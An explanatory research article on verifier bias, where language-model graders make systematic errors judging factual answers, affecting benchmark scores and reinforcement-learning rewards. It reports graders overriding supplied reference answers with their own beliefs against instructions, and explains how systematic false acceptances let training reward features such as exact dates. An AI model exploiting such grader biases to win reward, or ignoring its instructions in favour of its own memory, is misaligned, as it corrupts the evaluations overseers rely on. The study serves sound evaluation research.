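# Verifier bias: systematic error when a language model grades factual claims

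## How a language model grades factual claims, and when its errors are systematic

Verifier bias is systematic error in a language model's verdicts on whether statements are true. The model that gives the verdicts is called a grader, judge, or verifier. It reads an answer, usually written by another language model, and marks it correct or incorrect. Developers use graders in benchmarks, where the share of accepted answers becomes the tested model's score, and in training, where each verdict becomes a reward and the model learns to produce more of what the grader accepts. Random grading mistakes add noise to the scores and rewards. But if a grader accepts falsehoods more readily when they include an exact date, it raises the benchmark scores of models that write exact dates and rewards models in training for writing them.

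### Why models grade models

The oldest automatic method, exact match, compares the answer with a stored string, so it fails on ordinary variation in wording. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The list of stored answers may also be incomplete. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) identified this as the main reason string matching failed once models began to write free-form answers.

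In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people label 141 short answers as correct or incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a stored string, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Counting shared words is even more prone to accepting wrong answers, since a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one, as *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) points out.

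People can judge an answer by its meaning rather than its wording, but they are slow and expensive. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) graded 800 model responses by hand, using web search and calculators, and spent more than a minute on each. Training requires far more grades. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic for 500 steps with 256 answers per step, or 128,000 answers in total. At a minute each, a person would need about 2,100 hours to grade them.

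Many pipelines therefore combine methods. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks answers to its search questions by exact match, then sends only the ones that miss to a model grader. The grader can correctly accept a paraphrase or wrongly accept a false answer, but it can't reject an answer that already matched.

### Three set-ups

Grading set-ups differ in what the grader receives besides the question and the answer. In the first, it receives a reference answer, which is the answer or list of answers that a dataset supplies as correct. The grader then only has to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing, given the question. The grading prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for such graders, even forbids the grader to check the answer for itself. In the second set-up, the grader receives retrieved documents as evidence and has to find the relevant passage and decide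 whether it supports the claim. In the third, it receives only the question and the answer, and has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared grading with a reference answer, with evidence and with neither on the same 500 pairs from HaluEval, a collection of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong answers the grader flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The grader scored 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the evidence and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's lead over the evidence arises because the correct answers in this collection repeat the reference. The gap is smaller on hallucinated answers alone, where the grader caught 88.2% with the reference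 and 85.0% with the evidence.

A stronger grader does not make up for a missing source document or reference answer, at least within the range researchers have tried. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 claims to three graders whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. All three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Chandak and colleagues found the same on mathematics problems. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and a reference answer agreed with the true verdicts almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale that corrects for chance), while a model with 671 billion parameters and no reference answer reached 0.72.

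The advantage of a reference depends on the task having one right answer. Kumar and colleagues also tested news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable. A grader with the original article scored 0.769, while a grader with one human-written reference summary scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a grader with neither. They attribute this to faithful sentences looking unsupported when the reference omits them.

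### One biography, three sets of verdicts

Suppose a model writes four claims about Hanna Lorenz, an invented botanist. The first, that she grew up in Graz, is true. The second, that she won the Keller Medal in 1958, is false, because she won it in 1963. The third, that she "probably" studied in Vienna, is true but hedged. The fourth, that she played the cello in an amateur quartet, is true but recorded only in a private letter. The reference answer is "Botanist from Graz, Keller Medal 1963." The evidence is an encyclopedia article that covers Graz, the medal and Vienna but not the cello. Splitting a longer answer into claims like these is a separate task, which pipelines usually give to another model.

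| Claim | Truth | With reference | With evidence | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in Graz | true | accept | accept | accept |
| Won the medal in 1958 | false | reject | reject | accept |
| Probably studied in Vienna | true | reject | accept | accept |
| Played the cello | true | reject | reject | accept |

The first two columns of verdicts assume a strict rule that a claim without support fails. With the reference, the grader rejects the wrong medal date but also two true claims, the ones about Vienna and the cello. With the article, it accepts the Vienna claim but still rejects the cello claim. The last column shows one plausible outcome for an obscure person about whom the grader can recall nothing. The grader passes every claim because each sounds reasonable. It gets three of four right, the same as the grader with the article, but it would also have passed any other date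 for the medal.

Real graders without a reference or evidence do not always err in this direction. Chandak and colleagues found that over 80% of the errors of two leading models of the time were acceptances of wrong answers. When Kumar and colleagues had a model grade news summaries without the article, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors. Some of the difference may be because Kumar's grader had to find defects, while Chandak's had to decide whether an answer was right.

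The verdicts on Vienna and the cello also depend on rules written into the prompt. Feng and colleagues built a grader that treats an answer beginning with an expression of doubt as a committed answer, so adding "probably" does not lower the score. When neither the references nor the retrieved facts settle an answer, their grader falls back on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect". One of the graders they compared it with returns no score in such cases. In an audit of four earlier graders, they found that 79 to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so a benchmark that drops those answers mostly drops correct ones.

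### Two error rates

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it marks wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a grader with human annotators. The cells give percentages of all answers.

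| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but most of its errors were rejections of answers that people had marked correct. People marked 72.0% of the answers correct, and the grader rejected 10.8% of all answers from this group, a false rejection rate of 15.0%. People marked the other 28.0% incorrect, and the grader accepted 0.9% of all answers from that group, a false acceptance rate of 3.2%. A benchmark that relied on the grader would report 62.1% correct, whereas people found 72.0%. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the grader required.

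Graders can also be too lenient. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short science answers with checklists of ten points and asked which points each answer contained. The grader credited 10.4% of the absent points and missed 0.1% of the present ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a GPT-5.6-Sol grader agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93% of responses but scored all four tested models 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher than the annotators did. The order of the four models did not change, and leniency that is equal across models raises their scores without affecting comparisons between them.

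### Random and systematic error

For training, the most important distinction is between random and systematic grading errors. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the true verdict, it is independent of both the question and the answer. For example, the grader might reverse the true verdict on every wrong answer with one fixed probability and on every correct answer with another. An error is systematic if it also depends on the question and the answer, as when the grader accepts wrong numbers that are close to the right one, or any answer that contains a certain word. Both error rates stay constant under random error, whatever answers the grader receives, but under systematic error they change as training changes the model's answers.

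One-sided errors are not necessarily systematic by this definition. A grader could accept a random 10% of wrong answers and reject no correct ones. The errors of Zhu's grader are systematic because they cluster. Of the 130 checklist points, 5 account for 25 of the 85 errors, while an even spread would give those 5 points about 3 errors.

Averaging a grader's scores over several runs reduces only part of its error. Feng and colleagues split the score that an answer receives in one run into the truth, the grader's mean error on that answer over many runs, and a fluctuation that differs from run to run. Averaging R independent runs divides the standard deviation of the fluctuation by √R but does not change the mean error.

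Majority voting over repeated runs can reduce errors that vary between runs, but not errors that a grader makes every time. Suppose two graders each have a false acceptance rate of 20%. The first accepts any wrong answer with probability 0.2, independently in each run, so a majority of five runs accepts a wrong answer 5.8% of the time. The second accepts a wrong answer if and only if it contains an exact date, as a fifth of the wrong answers do, so its majority vote still accepts 20% however many runs it takes. Voting can also make an error more likely. If a grader accepts a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8 in each independent run, a majority of five accepts it with probability 0.94.

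Feng and colleagues call the mean error over runs "systematic", but Egashira uses the word differently. If a verdict were flipped at random once and then stayed fixed, the error would appear in every rerun, yet Egashira would still count it as random because nothing about the answer predicts it. Reruns can show how much a grader fluctuates, but finding out whether its stable errors follow a pattern requires comparing its verdicts with true labels.

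Measurements of repeated runs are consistent with this account, although they come from graders that chose the better of two answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to factual verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models on 29 tasks, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. However, repeated votes converge on the verdict the grader gives most often, which may be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between the errors of repeated votes for graders from the Qwen3 family. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest grader's accuracy from 0.463 to 0.482. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders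 and found two that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring an answer for its position in the prompt.

### Equal accuracy, different bias

Low accuracy and bias are separate faults, and bias can be entirely absent from the usual summary figures. Suppose two hypothetical graders check the same 200 answers, of which 100 are correct and 100 are incorrect. Half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones contain an exact date. Each grader makes 20 errors.

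| Answers | Errors of grader A | Errors of grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct, exact date | 5 | 0 |
| 50 correct, no date | 5 | 10 |
| 50 wrong, exact date | 5 | 10 |
| 50 wrong, no date | 5 | 0 |

Suppose graders A and B check the same 200 answers, 100 dated ones from one model and 100 undated ones from another. Half of each model's answers are true. Both graders are 90% accurate, with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 10%. Grader A accepts 50 answers from each model, so it scores both at 50%. Grader B accepts 10 false dated answers and rejects 10 true undated ones, so it scores the first model at 60% and the second at 40%, a gap of 20 points between two equally truthful models.

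A standard statistical correction helps only if it accounts for the pattern in the grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends that evaluators label a small set of answers by hand and use it to correct for the grader's bias across the full set. If a is the false acceptance rate, f the false rejection rate and p the share of answers that the grader accepts, the true share correct is (p − a) / (1 − a − f). With the pooled rates of 10%, grader B's 60% and 40% become 62.5% and 37.5%, which widens the false gap. With separate rates for each model (a = 0.2 and f = 0 for the dated answers, a = 0 and f = 0.2 for the undated), both become 50%. The hand-labelled set must therefore include each kind of answer that the grader might treat differently, so evaluators need some idea beforehand of what the grader responds to.

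### From verdicts to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question, and the grader gives each a reward, typically 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Egashira and colleagues credit to Zhihong Shao and colleagues (2024). It treats the answers to one question as a group and calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy answers the question about Lorenz's medal four times, with 1963, 1958, 1961 and 1970, and the grader accepts only 1963. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.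 The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

If the grader also accepts 1958, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The false answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1 and the true answer's falls from 1.73 to 1, so training reinforces both equally. If the grader instead rejects all four answers, including the true one, every reward equals the mean, no answer has an advantage, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Random errors don't reward any one habit of the policy more than another. But if the grader accepts 1958 because of a feature that many answers could share, training can reinforce that feature in group after group. In controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues, some systematic false acceptances halted the policy's progress or reversed it.

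## Grading against a reference answer: the grader's beliefs and the gaps in the list

A reference answer leaves a grader less to work out, but the grader can still draw on what it learned in training, and the reference may be wrong. Feng and colleagues found a dataset that gives Cleveland as the answer to "What is the largest city in Ohio?" Columbus is now larger, so a grader that follows the reference rejects the correct answer. Suppose someone corrects the dataset, but the grader was trained on older text that names Cleveland. If it relies on that training instead of the reference, it still rejects "Columbus". Making the grader follow references more strictly would fix this error, but it would also ensure the wrong verdict on the uncorrected dataset.

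### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often graders overrule a reference by giving graders false references. For each question, they kept the original reference, picked a false replacement, and generated two answers, one to agree with each reference. Pairing each reference with each answer gives four cases. For example, one question asks who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 football World Cup. The true answer is Gianluigi Buffon, and one false replacement is Jens Lehmann.

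| Reference supplied | Answer to grade | Verdict the instructions require |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | incorrect |

The grading prompt, which OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark, instructs the grader to compare the answer with a "gold target", so the required verdict depends only on whether the two match. Lee and colleagues tested thirteen graders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on questions from four datasets: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). They chose replacements in two main ways. A random swap takes another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. A plausible swap takes a wrong answer that a person might give, such as Lehmann. GPT-5 wrote the plausible answers,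 and the researchers kept only those that none of the graders judged true.

Random swaps on SciQ did the most damage. The table gives percentages for six of the graders. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejected although it matched the swapped reference | Accepted although it contradicted the swapped reference |
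|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what a grader would score by rejecting every answer. It accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that contradicted it, so its verdicts did not indicate whether an answer matched. It wasn't checking facts either, because the answers that contradicted the swapped reference were true and it rejected most of them. These results are consistent with GPT-4o accepting an answer only when it matched both the reference and the model's own memory, which no answer can do after a swap.

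The small thinking model erred in the other direction. It accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the false reference and 76.0% of the true answers that contradicted it, as if an answer only had to agree with either the reference or the model's own knowledge. If the reference is up to date and the grader's knowledge is not, GPT-4o would tend to reject both the new answer and the old one, and the small thinking model would tend to accept both. Either error would be a problem in training, because the policy would get almost the same reward for the old answer as for the new one.

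### Evidence that the grader's memory is responsible

To link the failure to parametric knowledge, Lee and colleagues took the questions on which a grader's own answer disagreed with the original reference and replaced the reference with the grader's answer. For one question, GPT-4o's answer, "secularism", replaced the original "separationism". The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. They conclude that graders can follow the procedure when the reference agrees with what they know, so the failure is not a general inability to follow the prompt.

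That conclusion is reasonable, but the test supports it less clearly than it seems to. On these questions, the original reference, not the swapped one, contradicts the grader's belief. If contradiction alone caused the errors, accuracy should have been lower under the original reference, but it was about equal under both. Graders may hold these beliefs weakly, since they tend to get these questions wrong, and so follow whichever reference they receive.

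Two other comparisons also suggest that the strength of the grader's memory matters. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with names from PopQA, drawn from either the 50 people whose Wikipedia pages were viewed most or the 50 whose pages were viewed least. Famous replacements caused much larger drops for every grader. A model has read a great deal about Dwayne Johnson without reading that he played the Elephant Man, but it may know nothing that rules out an obscure name. On FreshQA, the drop was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

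The result on changing facts is mildly reassuring about graders with outdated knowledge. When a fact changes, the new answer is usually plausible (another city in Ohio, say). When plausible alternatives replaced the reference answers in FreshQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.6% and GPT-5's from 100.0% to 99.7%. But GPT-4o rejected 20.1% of the answers that matched the replacement. If real updates behave like these swaps, a grader like GPT-4o would reject about one in five correct answers that are newer than its knowledge.

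### Prompts and more capable graders

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. Under the standard prompt, random swaps of the reference answer lowered its accuracy on SciQ by 48.7 points. Warning the grader that the gold target may differ from its own knowledge, and telling it to use only the target, reduced the loss to 34.1 points. With worked examples that had swapped references, the loss was 49.2 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points, and taking a majority vote over several such reasoned verdicts gave a loss of 65.4.

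A loss of 66 points means that accuracy under the swapped references was at most 34%, well below what the grader would have scored by rejecting every answer. It must often have accepted the true answer and rejected the one that matched the reference, in effect grading by its own knowledge. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the grader had overridden the reference. In one, the reference and the answer both gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The grader wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer wrong. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning helped, reducing the loss on SciQ from 22.0 to 17.8 points, or to 11.8 with the vote.

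Lee and colleagues also argue that larger models are no more reliable here, and that the failure reflects "a more fundamental limitation of current LLM judges". Their data support the point about size for models that answer without thinking. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-2.5 lost 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. But their results for other models contradict the broader claim. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of dataset and swap. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Size also helped among the thinking models, since the 4-billion-parameter one lost 40.0 points. Training a model to reason appears to help in a way that prompting GPT-4o to reason does not, though the experiment can't show how.

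GPT-5 is more than a year old. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, with reference answers computed from records of solar-cell experiments. It accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. This shows near-perfect matching, but it hardly tests whether the model follows a reference that contradicts its own beliefs, because a grader is unlikely to remember the median efficiency of some class of solar cell.

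On ordinary datasets the conflict is also rare, because most references are true and capable graders know many of the same facts. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts of a Gemini-2.5-Flash grader by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the expected answer was the actress in the 2003 film. The model had answered, correctly, that the boy and the girl in the story have no names, and the grader ignored the reference and accepted this. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. The Gemini grader occasionally drew on outside knowledge, and its label was more accurate in most of the disagreements.

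A grader can be right to overrule a false reference. Every swapped reference in Lee's experiment was false, so the experiment measures how closely graders follow the reference, not how accurately they judge facts about the world. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harm following a false reference can do. In that study, financial professionals wrote questions and reference answers and graded model responses. People also edited the references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, chance-corrected agreement between graders and experts was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. Graders that ignored the wrong references would have stayed near 0.46.

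### How often the reference is at fault

False references also occur outside experiments. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. They found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Other reference answers were correct when they were written but no longer are. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and looked up the current answers with an automatic search. As of July 2025, between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the stored answers to these questions were out of date. One benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

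Jiang and colleagues then counted how often a model gave the current answer but lost the point because the reference was outdated. Across eight models, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on most of the benchmarks, at 17% to 24%. The error is systematic because it penalises models for having recent knowledge. The figures are uncertain, since human reviewers found that the search extracted the right answer from its sources in only about 90% of the cases they checked.

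References can also be correct but incomplete. In Feng's study, some of the correct answers that exact match rejected differed from the reference only in wording. A model grader can recognize a rewording, but it can't use the list to recognize a correct answer that is missing from it. A dataset's reference-based labels marked 26 answers incorrect that Feng and colleagues' annotators judged correct after looking up the facts. Model graders given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while graders given relevant facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

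Most of the errors are false rejections. On 624 answers, a model grader that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. In a larger sample from the same dataset, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct were false. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false.

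### Why false rejections favour low confidence

Besides lowering a benchmark score, one-sided errors of this kind can affect decisions based on the grades. Feng and colleagues studied a developer who uses the grades to decide how far to trust a model's stated confidence. The model answers a question and gives a probability that its answer is correct. The developer can use that probability unchanged or adjust it with a correction fitted on graded answers, such as an isotonic map, a step function that never falls as the stated confidence rises. The developer keeps whichever rule has the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

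To see how grading errors enter, take a single answer to which rule A gives probability a and rule B gives probability b. If the label is ℓ, the difference between their squared errors is

(a − ℓ)² − (b − ℓ)² = a² − b² − 2ℓ(a − b).

The label appears only in the last term. Now compute the difference once with the grader's score s as the label and once with the true label Y, and subtract. The squares cancel, leaving

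−2(a − b)(s − Y).

Each answer's grading error, s − Y, is weighted by the gap between the two rules' probabilities for that answer, so an error has no effect where those probabilities are equal. The sum of the weighted errors over all answers is the total amount by which the grader shifts the comparison between the two rules. A negative total favours A.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, the isotonic rule assigns 0.72 to a correct answer and the model's raw confidence is 1.00. Exact match marks the answer wrong, so s − Y = −1. With the isotonic rule as A, the term is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56. The squared errors give the same result. Under the true label they are 0.0784 for the isotonic rule and 0 for raw confidence, so raw confidence has the lower error by 0.0784. Under the false label they are 0.5184 and 1, so the isotonic rule has the lower error by 0.4816, a shift of 0.56 in its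 favor.

For any false rejection, s − Y is negative, so the term always favours the rule with the lower probability. Every error exact match makes here is a false rejection, so the shifts add up wherever the same rule is the less confident one. On the 141 test answers, the rules that exact match selected were better than raw confidence by 0.239 under exact match but worse by 0.103 under human labels, a shift of 0.342. The entire shift comes from the 48 correct answers that exact match rejected. By the identity, the selected rules must have given those answers about 0.50 less probability on average than raw confidence did.

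In practice, these errors lead a system to withhold answers needlessly. If it shows an answer only when its probability is at least 0.8, the correct answer above passes at 1.00 and fails at 0.72. At that threshold, the selected rules withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence did, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. The evidence is thin, however. When the researchers repeated the study on 255 new questions, the selected rule was worse by only 0.017, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The identity is exact, but how much harm the errors do depends on the rules and the answers.

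### A grader that checks mismatches

FactForm, the grader Feng and colleagues built, relies on the asymmetry between matches and mismatches. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, and a second call condenses the retrieved passages into a short factual note. The answer therefore can't influence what the search finds, and FactForm uses the same note for every answer to the question.

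The grader then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a fixed form. It records whether the answer commits to one thing, then how the answer compares with the references. If the answer matches none of them, the grader records whether the note supports or contradicts it. The grader uses its own knowledge last. A program converts the path through the form into a score.

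| Path through the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No substantive answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference, or is more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Gives only some of the items asked for, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different, note silent, own knowledge says correct / unsure / incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

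The grader also checks whether the answer says something false about what the question asked. If it does, the score is multiplied by 0.25. The grader then estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, which makes up 10% of the final score. "Columbus" differs from the stored answer, "Cleveland", but the note supports it, so FactForm gives it 1.00.

Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with eight other graders on 998 new answers, 400 of which people labelled by looking up the facts. FactForm deducted an average of 0.082 points from correct answers, while model graders given only the references deducted 0.161 to 0.198. But FactForm also gave wrong answers an average of 0.073 points, compared with 0.027 from the strictest of those graders, which gives yes-or-no verdicts. Some of FactForm's false acceptances come from the notes. For example, it accepted 9 when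 the correct answer was 8 because a note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale.

The improvement comes entirely from answers the dataset had marked incorrect. On answers marked correct, the yes-or-no grader had a lower error than FactForm, averaged over true and false answers (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer. Its advantage may depend on the underlying model. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's average error was 0.071 on the answers that all the graders scored, compared with about 0.050 for the reference-only graders, a difference within the margin of error.

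FactForm can also accept wrong answers, because it doesn't consult the note when an answer matches a reference. An answer of "Cleveland" would earn full marks unless the separate check for false statements caught it. The risk is small on most trivia, where matches are rarely wrong, but larger on the time-sensitive questions that Jiang and colleagues collected.

### Grading with no reference

Grading without a reference avoids the reference's gaps but leaves the grader dependent on its own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders without a correct reference agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Letting the grader write its own reference does not solve this problem. When GPT-4o chose the better of two responses using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.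 A much smaller model with an expert's reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

Graders that lack the relevant knowledge are usually too lenient. In Kranti and Vajjala (2026), *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, graders working in three languages tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human annotations showed that the changes were generally improvements.

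Graders aren't always lenient, as results on Han's solar-cell questions show. The answers to these 755 questions are counts, medians, trends and similar quantities computed from 45,441 device records. Six systems produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct. The table gives the false acceptance rate followed by the false rejection rate, in percent.

| Grader | With reference | With retrieved material | With neither |
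|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1 / 2.3 | 8.9 / 33.2 | 11.1 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 40.9 | 45.7 / 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0 / 7.3 | 25.6 / 44.5 | 58.0 / 22.4 |

Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected nearly a third of the correct answers, while the smaller of the two Qwen models accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages barely helped Opus, because eight excerpts cannot establish a median over hundreds of articles. Han and colleagues also found that Opus's leniency depended on how a system had found its answer. Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that had queried the database, compared with 6% to 11% from systems that had searched the text. The two Qwen models were most lenient towards a system that answered from memory. They accepted 67.9% and 91.3% of its wrong answers and ranked it first of the six systems, although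 it was right only 4.2% of the time.

Overall scores can hide these errors. With retrieved material, Opus graded 20.8% of the answers as correct, almost exactly the true figure, because its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out. They would not cancel out in training, because each answer receives its own reward.

A grader that lacks a reference could also decline to judge when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that first uses its parametric knowledge, searches the web if it is too uncertain, and gives no verdict if it is still too uncertain. The method keeps the error rate among the verdicts it gives below a chosen limit, and searching lets it judge many more answers than it could from parametric knowledge alone. The limit does not cover the answers it declines to judge, and Feng's audit of earlier graders found that most answers marked "cannot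 judge" were correct.

### When to defer to the reference

When a question has one right answer that someone has computed or checked recently, the grader should follow the reference even if it contradicts the grader's own memory. Han's computed answers and the answer keys of mathematics benchmarks are references of this kind. In the experiments of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the most precise check was a program that compared the output with such a key. Feng and colleagues concede that matching is hard to beat when the references are complete and current. These are the questions where it matters most that the grader reliably follows the reference, and Lee's evidence suggests that models trained to reason do this better than older models with a stricter prompt.

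When the list may be incomplete, the grader should accept a match but look for evidence before rejecting a mismatch. It should consult its own memory last and give less than full credit to an answer supported only by that memory, as FactForm does. If a false acceptance does much more harm than a false rejection, a strict reference-only grader may be the better choice, since it gave wrong answers less than half as much credit as FactForm did. For facts that change, the grader should check even a match against a dated source, because the reference and the grader's memory may both contain the same outdated answer.

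## Grading long answers claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the individual sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained both. Evaluators therefore split the answer into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, retrieve evidence for it, have a grader accept or reject it, and combine the verdicts into a score. *ElementCheck* (2026) still describes extraction, retrieval and verification as the typical design. Each step can introduce errors that depend on how the answer is written and what it is about.

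### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. People corrected the lists and marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over the requests it did not decline. ChatGPT scored 58%. Labelling by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a grader to label each fact true or false.

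SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged but replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also added steps that rewrite vague references such as "he" or "the film" and discard claims irrelevant to the question. Wei and colleagues combined precision with a measure of quantity, because a model can get perfect precision by stating a single correct claim.

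Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, objected that FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, including statements that nobody could verify. SAFE's claim lists included "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "All My Sons has key themes". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model also reads the neighbouring sentences, so VeriScore doesn't need the separate rewriting step. It then uses each claim as a Google query and shows the grader up to ten results. Three raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

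### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the grader marks as supported, and K a fixed target. Then

precision P = S / T,

recall R = min(1, S / K),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

Recall in this sense counts up to K accepted claims, whatever they are about, so it does not measure whether the answer covers the important facts.

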